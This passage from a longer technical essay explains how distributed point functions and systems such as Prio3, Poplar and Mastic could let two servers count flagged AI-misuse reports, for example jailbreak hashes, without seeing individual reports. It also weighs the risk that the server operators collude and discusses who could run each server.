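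The same 1011 changes server B's right seed from 1001 to 0010. The seeds on the path only have to be random and unrelated, and they still are after this change, so the correction word can use a single 4-bit string for both children. The 2015 version's keys were about four times as long because it had two correction words per level, each with a separate string for each child.

### Eight categories and one report

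Suppose there are eight categories, numbered 0 to 7, and a client reports one event in category 5. In binary, 5 is 101, so the path turns right, then left, then right.

| Level | The path turns | Categories that leave the path here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Left | 6 and 7 |
| 3 | Right | 4 |

After the first correction, both servers have the same seed and control bit at the top of the left half of the tree, so they also match everywhere below it. The second correction makes them match on categories 6 and 7, and the third makes them match on category 4, so they differ only at category 5.

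Each server then converts the seed at every leaf into a number, and server B reverses the sign of each of its numbers. To keep the numbers small, this example works modulo 100. At category 2, both servers' seeds convert to 5. Server A keeps 5 and server B gets −5, which is 95 modulo 100, so their numbers add up to 0.

At category 5, server A's seed converts to 37 and server B's to 82. The final outputs must add up to 1 modulo 100, so the client puts a last correction, 54, in both keys. A server adds it only if its control bit at the leaf is 1, which is the case for server B. Server B computes 82 + 54 = 136 and reverses the sign to get -136, which is 64 modulo 100. Server A keeps 37, and 37 + 64 = 101, which is 1 modulo 100.

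| Category | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 18 | 73 | 5 | 91 | 44 | 37 | 62 | 29 |
| Server B | 82 | 27 | 95 | 9 | 56 | 64 | 38 | 71 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing in server A's row marks out the 37, and nothing in server B's row marks out the 64.

### Why the correction words don't reveal the path

Neither server can work out α from the correction words, although both can see them and the client computed them from α. At the fork above, server A knows its own seeds, 1100 on the left and 0101 on the right, and the correction string 1011. If the path turned right, server B's left seed must have been 0111 before the correction. If it turned left, server B's right seed must have been 1110. The generator could plausibly have produced either string, so server A has no reason to think one turn more likely than the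 other.

It could find out by trying every possible root seed for server B. There are only 16 possible 4-bit seeds, but there are 2^128 possible 128-bit seeds, far more than any computer could try.

The proof in the 2020 paper by Boyle and colleagues extends this argument to the whole key. At each fork, server B's generator produces two seeds and two control bits, all unknown to server A. The correction word depends on both control bits and the seed that leaves the path, but not on the seed that continues it. That seed therefore remains unknown to server A and supplies fresh randomness for the next level.

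The proof then replaces the correction words with random strings, one level at a time. Anyone who could notice a replacement could also distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which the assumption about the generator rules out. After the last replacement, the key is a random string, so it contains no information about the category.

### Adding up the reports

One report produces a vector with a single 1. The servers add up the vectors from all the reports to get a histogram. The 2015 paper by Boyle and colleagues already described this use. In its example, two or more servers hold a secret-shared table of website counters, and each visit from a phone increases one counter without any server learning which.

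Boneh, Boyle and colleagues (2020), in *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters*, set it out as a protocol for "subset histograms". The servers have a list of strings and want to know how many clients hold each one. For C clients, each with one string, it works as follows:

1. Client i runs Gen on its string α_i with β = 1 and sends one key to each server.
2. For each string σ on the list, server A evaluates all C of its keys at σ and adds up the results. Server B does the same with its own keys.
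3. Each server publishes its sum for every string on the list, and adding the two sums for σ gives the count for σ.

In the misuse setting, the servers would send their sums to the collector instead of publishing them. A client with several flagged events would send a pair of keys for each.

The proof that the count is right takes three lines. Write A_i(σ) and B_i(σ) for the two servers' evaluations of client i's keys at σ:

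- (A_1(σ) + … + A_C(σ)) + (B_1(σ) + … + B_C(σ))
- = (A_1(σ) + B_1(σ)) + … + (A_C(σ) + B_C(σ))
- = the number of clients whose string is σ.

The second line only changes the order of addition. The third follows from the DPF's correctness, since each bracket is 1 if the client's string is σ and 0 otherwise. With 64-bit numbers, the modulus is far larger than any likely count.

Suppose three clients report categories 5, 2 and 5, and the servers want the count for category 5. All arithmetic is again modulo 100. Server A's evaluations might be 37, 12 and 90, which add up to 39. Server B's would then be 64, 88 and 11, which add up to 63. The two sums add up to 102, or 2 modulo 100, which is the number of clients that reported category 5.

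This simple version assumes that clients follow the rules. A single malformed pair of keys could corrupt the whole histogram, so in a real system the servers must also check the keys.

### A watch list that clients cannot see

A client needs only its own string to make a pair of keys. It doesn't need to know which strings the servers will look up, so the servers can keep their list secret.

Boneh and colleagues give the example of a browser maker that suspects certain websites of using malware to set themselves as users' homepages. The company wants to know how many users have each suspect site as their homepage. It would rather not publish its list of suspects, because the sites could take evasive action and the accusations could bring legal trouble. With a DPF, every browser can report its homepage in secret-shared form, and the company learns the counts only for the sites on its list.

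No one is known to have built this for AI misuse, but a regulator could use it in much the same way. The strings might be hashes of known jailbreak templates, fingerprints of images, or the addresses of websites that phishing pages imitate. Developers and business customers would send a pair of keys for each flagged event, and the regulator would get counts for the strings it was watching. A developer that couldn't see the list would find it harder to improve its record by blocking only the listed jailbreaks, and attackers couldn't get the list by examining the software.

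It would also make it harder to test a guessed prompt against a published table of hashes, because the output has no entry for a string that isn't on the list. If the prompt is on the list, the output still includes its count, even if that count is 1.

Both servers need the list, so the regulator would have to trust the second operator to keep it confidential. But the second operator could also refuse additions to the list, such as a political slogan added to a list of jailbreaks. A server that evaluates its keys at an extra string gets only random-looking numbers, which are useless without the other server's sum. To judge which additions to refuse, the second operator would need to see the strings themselves and not only their hashes.

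Published counts can also reveal the list. Even if the table doesn't name the strings, an attacker could submit 500 reports of one string and check whether any total rises by about 500. A secret watch list therefore works best if the results stay with the regulator, or if the public gets only a coarse version.

Matching is exact, which is a bigger limitation for prompts than for web addresses because changing one word of a jailbreak gives a completely different hash. To match reworded versions, the client's software would first have to reduce each prompt to a standard form, and jailbreak writers would presumably learn to vary whatever that form preserved.

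The codes must also be long enough to avoid accidental matches. Suppose the list has 1,000 strings and a million reports a month concern something else. That makes a billion pairs a month, each with a 1 in 2^n probability of matching by chance if the codes are n bits long. With 20-bit codes there would be about 950 false matches a month, or nearly one for every string on the list. With 32-bit codes there would be one every four months or so, and with 64-bit codes practically none. Moving from 20 bits to 64 increases the key from 349 bytes to 1,064, a small increase that is worthwhile when a count might be as low as 12.

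### When the keys are worth the trouble

A key contains the server's root seed, one correction word for each of the n levels and the final correction. If seeds have λ bits and output numbers have g bits, the formula from the 2020 paper comes to:

key length = n(λ + 2) + λ + g bits.

With 128-bit seeds and 64-bit counts, this compares with an ordinary shared vector as follows:

| Possible strings | DPF key for one server | Ordinary shared vector for one server |
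|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73 bytes | 64 bytes |
| 16 | 89 bytes | 128 bytes |
| 1,024 | 187 bytes | 8 KiB |
| 2^20 | 349 bytes | 8 MiB |
| 2^64 | 1,064 bytes | about 148 exabytes |

For eight categories, the DPF key is longer than the vector. Doubling the number of categories doubles the vector's length but adds only 130 bits to the key, so with a thousand categories the key is much shorter.

The table somewhat overstates the upload for ordinary sharing, because only one server needs the full vector. The other server's share is random, so the client can generate it from a 16-byte seed and send just the seed. This nearly halves the upload but gives up perfect secrecy, because hiding the category now depends on the security of the generator that expands the seed. DPF keys can also shrink, because the correction words are the same in both keys and don't need to be secret, so a client could send them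 once. For 2^20 strings, the two keys together would then take 365 bytes instead of 698.

Counting over a short public list of categories doesn't require a DPF. For this case, Barnes and colleagues specify Prio3Histogram, a variant of Prio3, which succeeded an earlier system called Prio. The client splits one number per category into shares for the two servers and includes the proof described earlier that one of the numbers is 1 and the rest are 0.

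The proof has two parts. The easier part shows that the entries add up to 1. Each server adds up its own shares, and the two sums together must equal 1. The harder part shows that every entry is 0 or 1. The equation x(x − 1) = 0 holds only when x is 0 or 1, so an entry of 5, from a client trying to vote five times, would give 20 and fail.

Working alone, each server can add shares but cannot multiply two secret values. The client does the multiplications instead, encodes the results in a polynomial and splits the polynomial into shares. The servers test it at a random point, where a false polynomial would almost certainly give the wrong value. To keep the proof short, the scheme checks all the entries together by multiplying the result for each entry by a different power of a random number and adding the products. The total is 0 if every entry is valid and almost certainly nonzero otherwise.

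Prio3Histogram uses 16 bytes for each number rather than eight. For 16 categories, the vector takes 256 bytes, and the draft's formulas give a 368-byte proof with the recommended settings. The leader receives these 624 bytes and a few small extras, while the helper receives little more than a seed. The million flagged events a month in the worked example would take about 624 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop could store. The DPF's 89 bytes would save some space, but that figure doesn't include any check on the keys.

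Even a public list of a thousand categories would be manageable with Prio3Histogram, at roughly 19 gigabytes a month including the proofs. A list of 2^20 categories would be too large, at 16 MiB per report and about 17 terabytes a month. A DPF would reduce that upload to less than a gigabyte a month, but the servers would have to expand every key.

The choice therefore depends mostly on the list. Prio3Histogram is simpler if the list is public and has up to a few thousand entries, while a DPF is a better fit if the list is much longer or clients mustn't see it. Most of the misuse categories developers publish today would fit on a short public list, so a regulator's first misuse histogram probably wouldn't need a DPF.

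Adding a third server would make the keys much larger, because the trick of making two seeds equal so that they cancel works for exactly two parties. The 2015 paper also gives a version for three or more servers that stays private even if all but one collude, but its keys grow with the square root of N. For three servers, 2^20 strings and 64-bit outputs, a key would take about 96 KiB, roughly 280 times the size of a two-server key.

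The draft standards don't include a plain DPF. The closest option is Poplar1, which uses an incremental DPF, a variant that also gives counts for the beginnings of strings. If the collector requests counts only for complete strings, Poplar1 produces a subset histogram. Under the draft's message formats, a report on a 20-bit string takes about 1.1 kilobytes per server, about three times the size of a plain DPF key, because it includes values for every level of the tree and the material for checking them.

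Poplar1 also forbids the servers from evaluating the same report twice at the same level of the tree, because reusing the random values behind the check could expose the client's string. A regulator would therefore need its full watch list ready before the count, or would have to wait for new reports. If it learned of a new jailbreak in May, it could not count that jailbreak in April's reports if the servers had already evaluated those reports at the level of complete strings.

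## Can the servers find misuse patterns that nobody listed?

A watch list covers only the misuse patterns that its compilers already know about. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads among the customers of fifty firms, and each firm sees it thirty times in a month. No single firm has much reason to notice it, and the regulator can't list a jailbreak it hasn't heard of. The 1,500 uses might stand out in a pooled count.

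A jailbreak like this would be a heavy hitter, a string whose count passes a set threshold. Boneh and colleagues give the example of a browser maker that wants to know which web addresses crash its browser for more than 1,000 people, but should learn nothing about the addresses that crash it for fewer. The servers can't check the count of every possible string, because there are about 10^77 strings of 256 bits. Poplar, the system Boneh and colleagues built, instead assembles the popular strings one bit at a time. The Poplar1 scheme in the draft standard is a version of it.

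### Searching one bit at a time

If three reports contain the string 0110, then at least three reports begin with 0, with 01 and with 011. So if only one report begins with 00, the servers can ignore every string that begins with 00.

Suppose ten clients each report a four-bit code, and the servers want every code with at least three reports. Four clients report 0110 and three report 1011. The other three report 0111, 0001 and 1100. The servers count how many reports begin with 0 and how many with 1, keep the beginnings that at least three reports share, add a 0 and a 1 to each, and count again:

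| Length | Beginnings counted, with number of reports | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0 (6), 1 (4) | 0, 1 |
| 2 bits | 00 (1), 01 (5), 10 (3), 11 (1) | 01, 10 |
| 3 bits | 010 (0), 011 (5), 100 (0), 101 (3) | 011, 101 |
| 4 bits | 0110 (4), 0111 (1), 1010 (0), 1011 (3) | 0110, 1011 |

This search takes 14 counts, only slightly fewer than the 16 for a full list, but the saving grows quickly as strings get longer. If the threshold is 0.1% of all reports, at most 1,000 beginnings of any one length can pass it, since each report has only one beginning of that length. The servers therefore need at most 2,000 counts per bit, or 512,000 for a 256-bit string, however many clients there are.

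The regulator has to choose the threshold carefully, because Poplar1's rule against reusing reports also prevents a second search of the same reports with a lower threshold.

### One key for every prefix

A prefix is the beginning of a string. A client that holds 0110 has to give the servers shares of a 1 at the prefixes 0, 01, 011 and 0110, and shares of a 0 everywhere else. It could make a separate DPF for each length, but for 256-bit strings the key would take 543 KB. Boneh and colleagues introduced the incremental DPF, which does the same thing with a 6.2 KB key.

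It uses the same tree as an ordinary DPF, but turns seeds into numbers at every level instead of only at the leaves.

A server stretches each seed into two parts, a fresh seed for the next level of the tree and a number for the current level. The two must be separate because the correction that fixes the number would otherwise give away information about the seeds further down. The key contains one extra correction per level, which makes the servers' two numbers add up to 1 on the path and 0 everywhere else. The servers can then count a prefix in the same way as a complete string.

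### How long a search takes

Boneh and colleagues tested Poplar with 400,000 simulated clients, each holding a 256-bit string, and a threshold of 0.1%, or 400 clients. One server was in California and the other in Virginia, each a single machine with 32 virtual cores. The search took 54 minutes and used under 70 KB of communication per client. Boneh and colleagues estimated that with 20 machines on each side, Poplar could handle ten million clients in just over an hour.

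At the same speed, the servers would process the worked example's one million flagged events per month in about two and a quarter hours, which is fast enough for a monthly report. The threshold would then be 1,000 reports. Lowering it to 100 could require up to ten times as much work, because up to ten times as many prefixes could pass.

This is an early result, and about 86% of the time was spent checking that clients had sent valid keys. In *Mastic*, Mouris, Patton and colleagues (2025) describe a check that takes much less work. As each server works down the tree, it computes a short proof string for every node it visits. If the two servers' strings match, the report has a non-zero value at at most one node on that level. The servers also check that the value at each node equals the sum of the values at its two children, so a report can't gain votes on the way down. They condense these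 checks into one hash per report and compare the hashes. Mastic needs one round of messages at each level, compared with Poplar's two.

In tests by Mouris and colleagues, Mastic was roughly ten times as fast as Poplar on the same machines. In an earlier version of the paper, with a million clients, 256-bit strings and a 1% threshold, Mastic took 18 minutes when each report also carried a list of five numbers, and 44 minutes when the list had thirty. These times aren't directly comparable with Poplar's 54 minutes, because Mastic ran on larger machines and with a threshold ten times as high. In a month with a million flagged events, a 1% threshold would miss any jailbreak with fewer than 10,000 uses.

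In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Distribution Statistics Analytics on Mobile Spatial Data*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use incremental DPFs with two servers to count the vehicles or drones in a region. They assume that every client reports honestly, which would be risky when counting misuse.

### What could the string be?

The web address is the obvious string to use for a browser crash, but several strings could be used for AI misuse, and the choice largely determines what a search could find.

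A classifier could label each flagged prompt with the number of the jailbreak template it most resembles. This handles rewording well because the classifier does the matching. But every numbered template is already on a list, so the search would find no new ones. It would only spare the servers from counting templates that hardly anyone uses.

A web address is more promising because it is already an exact string, and nobody has to list it beforehand. People may ask a chatbot for a page that imitates a particular bank's site, or for code that sends stolen data to a particular server. If a thousand requests from different firms named the same obscure domain, that would be a good sign of a campaign. Poplar's 256 bits can hold a domain name of about 40 characters. The client's software should probably drop the rest of the address, which may contain a username or a password-reset code.

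The most general choice is a hash of the prompt, taken after software standardizes the text by lowercasing it and removing punctuation and extra spaces. This would find jailbreaks copied unchanged from a forum. It would miss paraphrases, as a watch list would. If people use a jailbreak 5,000 times in a month, but in fifty wordings with 100 uses each, a search with a threshold of 1,000 finds nothing. Boneh and colleagues leave the search for "heavy clusters", groups of similar strings, to future work. Fingerprints that group prompts by meaning might help, but they have their own problems.

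The threshold also counts reports, not people. Poplar assumes each client holds one string, but one person who runs the same prompt 1,000 times through an API could produce 1,000 reports. The search would then reveal a prompt that only one person had written. To prevent this, clients could report each string at most once per account per month, although that would require the firms to recognise the same person across accounts.

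### Turning a popular hash back into text

The regulator can't read a prompt from a popular hash alone. Boneh and colleagues suggest that each client attach its full text at a random position below its hash in the tree. When a hash turns out to be popular, the servers open one of these positions and check that the text there produces the hash. If it doesn't, they try another. The regulator would then read a prompt, but normally one that many clients had sent.

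Balle, Bell and colleagues describe an attack on simple versions of this idea in *Hash-Prune-Invert*. An attacker who suspects someone typed a particular sentence can submit many fake reports that contain the sentence's hash but no text. This makes the hash popular, but the servers can recover the text only if a real client sent it, so the attacker learns whether a client sent the sentence.

The solution is to check how strongly the reports agree on each bit of the text. For each bit, the servers compare how many reports with that hash have a 0 and how many have a 1. They take the smallest difference between the two counts for any bit, add noise to it, and publish the text only if the result is large enough. Fake reports without text don't change the counts, so a single real report would produce a difference of 1, and the servers would almost certainly withhold the text. The servers do this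 comparison in encrypted form, so they don't see the counts either.

If an outsider hashes a guessed prompt and finds the hash among the published heavy hitters, they learn only that many reports contained that prompt, which is fairly harmless. A dishonest server can also test guesses about rare prompts, because it can influence where the search goes.

### What the search gives away

In the four-bit example, the servers were supposed to find only 0110 and 1011. They also learned that one report began with 00, that another began with 11, and that a third was exactly 0111, which they counted because it was next to a popular code. They didn't learn which clients had sent these reports. Boneh and colleagues describe this leakage as modest.

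How much a shared prefix reveals depends on the strings. Even similar prompts have unrelated hashes, so a rare hash usually shares only its first few bits with a popular one, and those bits mean nothing. A web address, however, begins with the site's name. If 2,000 clients each report a different page on the same website, no page reaches a threshold of 1,000, but the site's name does.

A regulator might want to publish that count for the whole site. Barnes and colleagues advise against using Poplar1's intermediate counts for anything except the search, because Poplar1's protection against a client that votes twice is weaker for these counts than for counts of complete strings. Making the site's name the complete string from the start would be safer.

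A dishonest server can learn much more by lying about its sums. In the example, one report contains 1100, and the search should stop at the prefix 11 because only one report begins with it. Suppose server B adds 2 to its sum for 11. The total now appears to be 3, so the search continues. B does the same for 110 and 1100, then subtracts the 2 it added and learns that exactly one client reported 1100.

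Boneh and colleagues' protocol stops if too many prefixes reach the threshold. With ten reports and a threshold of three, at most three prefixes can reach it at any level if the counts are correct. This check would catch a server that raised every count, but here only 01, 10 and 11 reach the threshold at the second level, so B stays within the limit.

Barnes and colleagues call this a "steering attack". Their version requires a dishonest server working with the collector. Balle and colleagues show that in Poplar a single corrupted server is enough, because the servers exchange their sums directly. In both cases the other server can be honest, so the attack works even when the non-collusion assumption holds. The attack exposes a string but not its sender. That may be tolerable for a coarse code, but a prompt's text could easily identify its writer.

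Barnes and colleagues recommend differential privacy for any heavy-hitter application and consider it the only practical general defence against steering. Each server adds random noise to its sums, so server B can no longer tell whether one client or none reported 1100.

Because of the noise, the search can miss strings that are only slightly above the threshold. Balle and colleagues give formulas for the margin a string needs to be found reliably. The figures here apply those formulas to a month with a million reports and 100 popular strings, a total epsilon of 1, and a one in 100 million allowance for the privacy limit to fail. Under these conditions, their improved version of Poplar is 95% certain to find every 256-bit string that exceeds the threshold by about 2,900 reports. For whole prompts of 1,000 characters, the margin rises to about 18,000. Searching short hashes and then recovering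 the text with their voting method lowers it to about 2,400 for prompts of any length. These are worst-case guarantees, and a search would often find strings with smaller margins.

A private search is much better suited to finding jailbreaks that thousands of people copy than rare and dangerous requests. It would miss the twelve suspected requests for help with a biological weapon in the worked example, even if all twelve used the same words.

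### Counting by region or model version

Mastic can also break a histogram down by attributes such as region or model version. Each report contains a string and a "weight", which can be a list of numbers. If an event from a German user of version 5 is flagged as fraud, the string would encode "Germany, version 5", and the weight would be the usual list of sixteen numbers, with the 1 in the fraud position.

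The servers choose combinations, follow the tree to each one and add up the weights there. This produces a separate 16-category histogram for each combination, and neither server learns which region or version any single report came from. A regulator could use these histograms to see whether fraud requests rose after a developer released a new model, or whether one country accounted for the increase.

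Prio3 could do the same with one long list, but the list would need an entry for every category in every combination. Mouris and colleagues compared the two for browser telemetry, using 100 categories and 1,024 combinations. Each report was about 53 KB with Mastic and 1.6 MB with Prio. For a million clients, Mastic took 103 seconds to produce the totals for one combination and about nine minutes for ten. Clients didn't need to know in advance which combinations the servers would ask for.

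A simpler option is to attach the region and version to each report in plain text, so the servers can sort reports before adding them up. Mouris and colleagues object that this hides each user only among others with the same attributes. That would be a problem for a user's device that is in a small country and running a test version of a model. A plain label would often be good enough for a developer that sends thousands of reports at a time.

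The draft by Barnes and colleagues mentions this kind of grouping but doesn't specify Mastic, which is defined in a separate draft, IETF's *Mastic* (2024). A developer that wanted the feature today would have to use a specification that is less settled than Prio3's.

Weights could also make the search for new jailbreaks more useful. Mouris and colleagues describe a system for finding websites with connection problems. The string is the site's domain, and the weight records whether the connection worked or which error occurred. The servers look for domains with a high error rate, so that popular sites don't dominate the results. With a million clients and 30 possible outcomes, the servers computed the overall totals for each error in about 10 seconds and the list of affected domains in 44 minutes.

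For AI misuse, the string could be the hash of a jailbreak and the weight could record whether the model refused. The servers would then look for the jailbreaks with the highest success rates, which a safety team would probably want to fix before the ones people try most often. Clients would have to report both refused and successful attempts, and a classifier would have to tell them apart. The servers would also need a minimum count, since a jailbreak that succeeded on its only attempt has a success rate of 100%.

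## What if the two servers collude?

Every count described so far depends on the two servers keeping their shares from each other. Geoghegan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one server, the collector and some of the clients. This attacker still learns nothing about the other clients' reports beyond the total. In Poplar, Boneh and colleagues also let the attacker's server break the protocol in any way and work with any number of dishonest clients. The server then learns only the limited information about rare strings described earlier.

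A regulator could therefore run one server, act as the collector and submit reports of its own, and still not find out which bank had a flagged event. (If every other report in the batch were its own, the total would give away the last one, but that is a weakness of totals and not of secret sharing.)

The privacy guarantee fails if the two servers collude, because together they can recover every report. Barnes and colleagues leave it to whoever builds the application to prevent collusion.

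### What pooled shares reveal

In the earlier example with eight categories, the servers' numbers for one report added up to 0 at category 2 (5 + 95, modulo 100) and to 1 at category 5 (37 + 64). If the two operators pool their shares, they can do this addition for any single report and find its category, which is the one where the sum is 1. Long strings are hardly any safer, because the operators don't have to try every possible string. They can go down the tree and compare seeds at each fork, since only the seeds on the path to the reported string differ. A 256-bit string takes 256 such comparisons, and an ordinary laptop could probably decode a month's million reports within minutes.

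Colluding operators would get a code rather than a prompt. But the leader's operator also knows which client uploaded the report and when, so the two might learn that a particular bank's software flagged a request for malware at 10:14 on Tuesday. If the code is a hash, they can test guesses against it. If clients attach the full text to make popular prompts readable, the operators can read the unpopular ones too.

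The servers could also collude selectively. In the worked example, 12 of a million events fall in the biological weapon category. Each server could evaluate its keys at that category alone and exchange only those results. The operators would then know which 12 reports to look into, and would learn only that each of the other reports belonged to some other category. Two well-meaning operators might find this easy to justify, even though some of the 12 are probably false alarms.

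### Stored shares

Pooling shares doesn't change the published histogram, so neither the clients nor the public would notice. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) says that "pooling Shares leaves no trace" in a scheme for digital wills, where registrars hold shares for decades. It adds that, according to research on bribery, people can organise and pay for such collusion without trusting one another. Two well-known organisations with a contract would be harder to bribe than those registrars, who come from an open market, but their collusion would be just as hard to detect.

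The servers could also collude years after the reports are collected. Their operators may be honest today, but one could later buy the other, or a new government could take control of both. If they still have their shares, they can combine them to read the old reports.

Deleting shares early reduces this risk. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that a server doesn't have to store complete reports, only its running total for each batch and a list of report IDs to catch duplicates. With a short list of categories, the servers could check each report, add it to the totals and delete it within a day. In the worked example, about 33,000 reports would then be exposed at any time, compared with a million if the servers kept them for 30 days.

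Outsiders can't easily verify that a server has deleted anything. The helper's share also passes through the leader in encrypted form, and the leader could keep a copy. If the helper's decryption key leaked years later, the leader could read that share even if the helper had deleted its own copy. The helper should therefore also replace its key regularly and destroy the old one.

Deleting keys early works less well with DPFs. The servers need the keys until a search for heavy hitters reaches the last bit, and a regulator that expects to add to its watch list has a reason to want them kept longer.

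### Failures without a conspiracy

Geoghegan and colleagues point out that even if both operators are honest, a cloud company that stores both sets of unencrypted shares can combine them. Kleber (2022) asked in an online standards discussion whether two non-colluding servers also need two cloud providers that people trust not to collude. Encrypting the stored files doesn't fully solve the problem, because the servers have to decrypt the shares to use them. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, note that if both servers run in one cloud data centre, a malicious employee could read the memory of both.

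Running the two servers on different clouds is possible but awkward. In 2020 the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American non-profit, helped build a system that collected statistics on COVID-19 exposure alerts from phones. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, explains that the partners put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's. A program on Amazon's cloud needed four exchanges of credentials before it could fetch a file from Google's, and he warns that a mistake in any part of this setup could leave a security hole.

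Shared administrators are another weak point. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* that a developer who rents one server from Amazon and the other from Microsoft still has administrative control of both, so anyone who stole the developer's credentials would get both sets of shares. Shared software creates a similar risk. ISRG publishes its server program, Janus, for anyone to use, which makes it easier to set up a second server. But if both operators run Janus, one serious bug could expose both servers.

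Clients also need to know which encryption keys belong to the two servers. In the COVID-19 system, a certificate authority controlled by Apple vouched for both keys, so in principle Apple could have vouched for two keys of its own. This added little risk on iPhones because Apple already writes their operating system. In the newer DAP standard, clients fetch each server's key from that server.

Someone could also break into both servers. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. But if there is also a 1 in 200 chance that a single flaw opens both servers, that risk is more than ten times as large, and the two-server design is much weaker than the first figure suggests. An attacker could also copy one server's shares in March and the other's in October, if the second server still has them.

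A court or government could order both operators to hand over their shares, even if both are honest. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) mentions subpoenas and breaches as risks of keeping raw data on a central server. With two servers in the same country, the authorities would need two orders instead of one. Early deletion protects old reports, but a court might order the operators to keep new ones.

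A government that wants the prompts sent to an ordinary hosted chatbot can request them directly from the developer, which often keeps them for up to 30 days. Legal compulsion is a bigger threat when the clients are TEEs, users' devices or business customers, because the shares may then be the easiest records to obtain.

### Finding a second operator

Jones and Geoghegan call finding an independent organisation to run the second server "the hardest barrier" to deployment. Dauterman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after surveying systems that divide trust between organisations. Some divided it properly, but only after a lot of work. Meta, for example, had a system for measuring the effect of advertisements jointly with advertisers, and at first each new advertiser took months to add. Others didn't divide trust properly. At the surveyed firms that guard cryptocurrency keys, a single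 company set up and maintained all the machines that held the pieces of a key.

*Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes recruiting outside operators as "manual, lengthy, and expensive". An operator has to keep its server available and secure, recover quickly from faults, restrict everyone's access (including the recruiting company's), and have a good reputation with users.

Flock avoids the search by having each user's software set up the additional servers in accounts that belong to the user. On average it took 5% longer than a conventional deployment, and the cloud bill ranged from about two-thirds to a little over twice as much. But it works only when each computation uses public data or data that belongs to one user. A misuse histogram combines many people's data, so Flock can't replace the second operator. (One of Flock's applications is private database lookup, the original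 purpose of DPFs, but that is reading from a table and not counting.)

In the COVID-19 system, ISRG ran one server and the US National Cancer Institute ran the other, according to Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, added the two totals and passed them to the health authorities. Apple and Google received the encrypted reports from phones, removed details such as internet addresses, and forwarded them without keeping copies.

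This shows that a government institute and a non-profit can share such a job, though coordination was difficult. Geoghegan recalls that the partners had no common calendar system, and a full test needed two phones and software from at least three organisations.

The phones also added random noise before splitting their reports. This noise would have remained even if both servers had colluded, but it was weak. With the published setting, an epsilon of 8, a phone flipped each entry with a probability of 1/(e^8 + 1), or about 1 in 3,000. Someone with both shares of a 16-entry report would have read every entry correctly more than 99% of the time. The system's strong privacy came from adding many phones' reports together, and colluding servers could have bypassed that protection by reconstructing each report separately.

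Firefox has the longest record. Pitman (2023), in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, describes a system in which Mozilla runs one server and ISRG's Divvi Up service runs the other. Mozilla is also the collector. By July 2026, according to Jones and Geoghegan, Divvi Up had processed over 4.5 billion reports from Firefox and other applications in more than three years. In some weeks it processed more than 450 million. At that rate, the worked example's million flagged events would arrive in 22 minutes.

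None of these counts is known to have used DPFs. Apple and Google's paper describes ordinary additive sharing in the style of Prio, and Pitman says the Firefox metrics used it too. Pitman expected to begin testing Poplar soon, but Jones and Geoghegan, writing almost three years later, mention only counts, sums, histograms and similar statistics. Both methods need a second operator, so the experience with operators carries over to DPFs, though the experience with the software carries over less well.

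Billions of reports also don't show that the operators never colluded, since collusion wouldn't change the totals. The evidence against collusion is mostly about incentives. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) argues that ISRG has staked its reputation on running the service faithfully, so it would have a strong reason to refuse even if Mozilla asked it to cheat.

### Which pairs would suit misuse reporting?

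Boneh and colleagues suggest that the owner of an app store and the developer of an app could run the two servers. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be a cloud company and the developer whose model it hosts. But a regulator would probably want at least one server to be run by an organization outside the industry.

**A developer and its regulator.** The two are often adversaries, which should make them less likely to collude. But a regulator with the power to demand a developer's records could also demand its shares, so a law would have to forbid it from asking for individual shares. Both may also want to identify the business customer behind a dangerous request. If the developer is also the client, as with a hosted chatbot, it already has the data that the shares are meant to hide.

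**A developer and a non-profit** could run one server each, as Mozilla and ISRG do for Firefox, using software that is available to others. The difficulty is the non-profit's funding. Mozilla's *Firefox service providers and partners* lists ISRG's Divvi Up among the companies and organisations that work for Mozilla, and ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* describes another source of funding. Neither fact suggests misconduct, but Meta also develops AI models, so its funding would matter more if ISRG were counting the misuse of those models. Mozilla and ISRG are also both American, so a US court could order both to hand over their shares.

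**Two regulators in different countries** give the best protection against a single court. If one were in California and the other in Europe, neither government could easily order the other's regulator to open its files. The regulators might still cooperate willingly, since regulators often exchange information about investigations and both would want to know who was behind the 12 events about a biological weapon. They should therefore agree not to exchange shares even in an emergency, or state publicly who can make an exception.

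If two competing auditors run the servers, each has a commercial reason to watch the other. *MORSE* (2024) makes this argument for rival cloud companies. A firm that reveals its shares gives its competitor evidence of a data leak, which the competitor could use to take legal action and win customers. The argument is less convincing if one developer hires both auditors, because the developer could pressure both. The auditors might also use the same cloud provider unless their contracts forbid it.

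A combination closer to the COVID-19 system would probably be better than any of these. A regulator could run one server and a non-profit in another country could run the other, with the developers acting only as clients. A fee on all developers could fund the non-profit, so that no single company could threaten to withdraw the money. The two operators would still have to trust the developers' reports, and either operator could spoil the count by publishing a false total.

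### What a third server would add

With three servers and ordinary secret sharing, all three have to collude to open a report. Barnes and colleagues say that Prio3 works with any number of servers and stays private if just one is honest. Each additional server adds little to the upload, because it receives little more than a seed. The drawbacks are mainly organisational. Someone has to find a third operator, and any one of the three can stop the count by going offline. DAP also currently supports only two servers.

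Barnes and colleagues warn that Poplar1 doesn't work with more than two servers, because its seeds cancel only in pairs. The 2015 design works with three or more, but the 96 KiB key given earlier is for servers that combine their outputs by XOR, which would show only whether each category's count was odd or even. Damie, Hahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *DDH-based schemes for multi-party Function Secret Sharing* that adapting the design to actual sums multiplies the key length by q^((p−1)/2), where p is the number of servers and q is the modulus. With three servers and a modulus of a million, the key would be a million times longer, which is far longer than the vector it was meant to replace.

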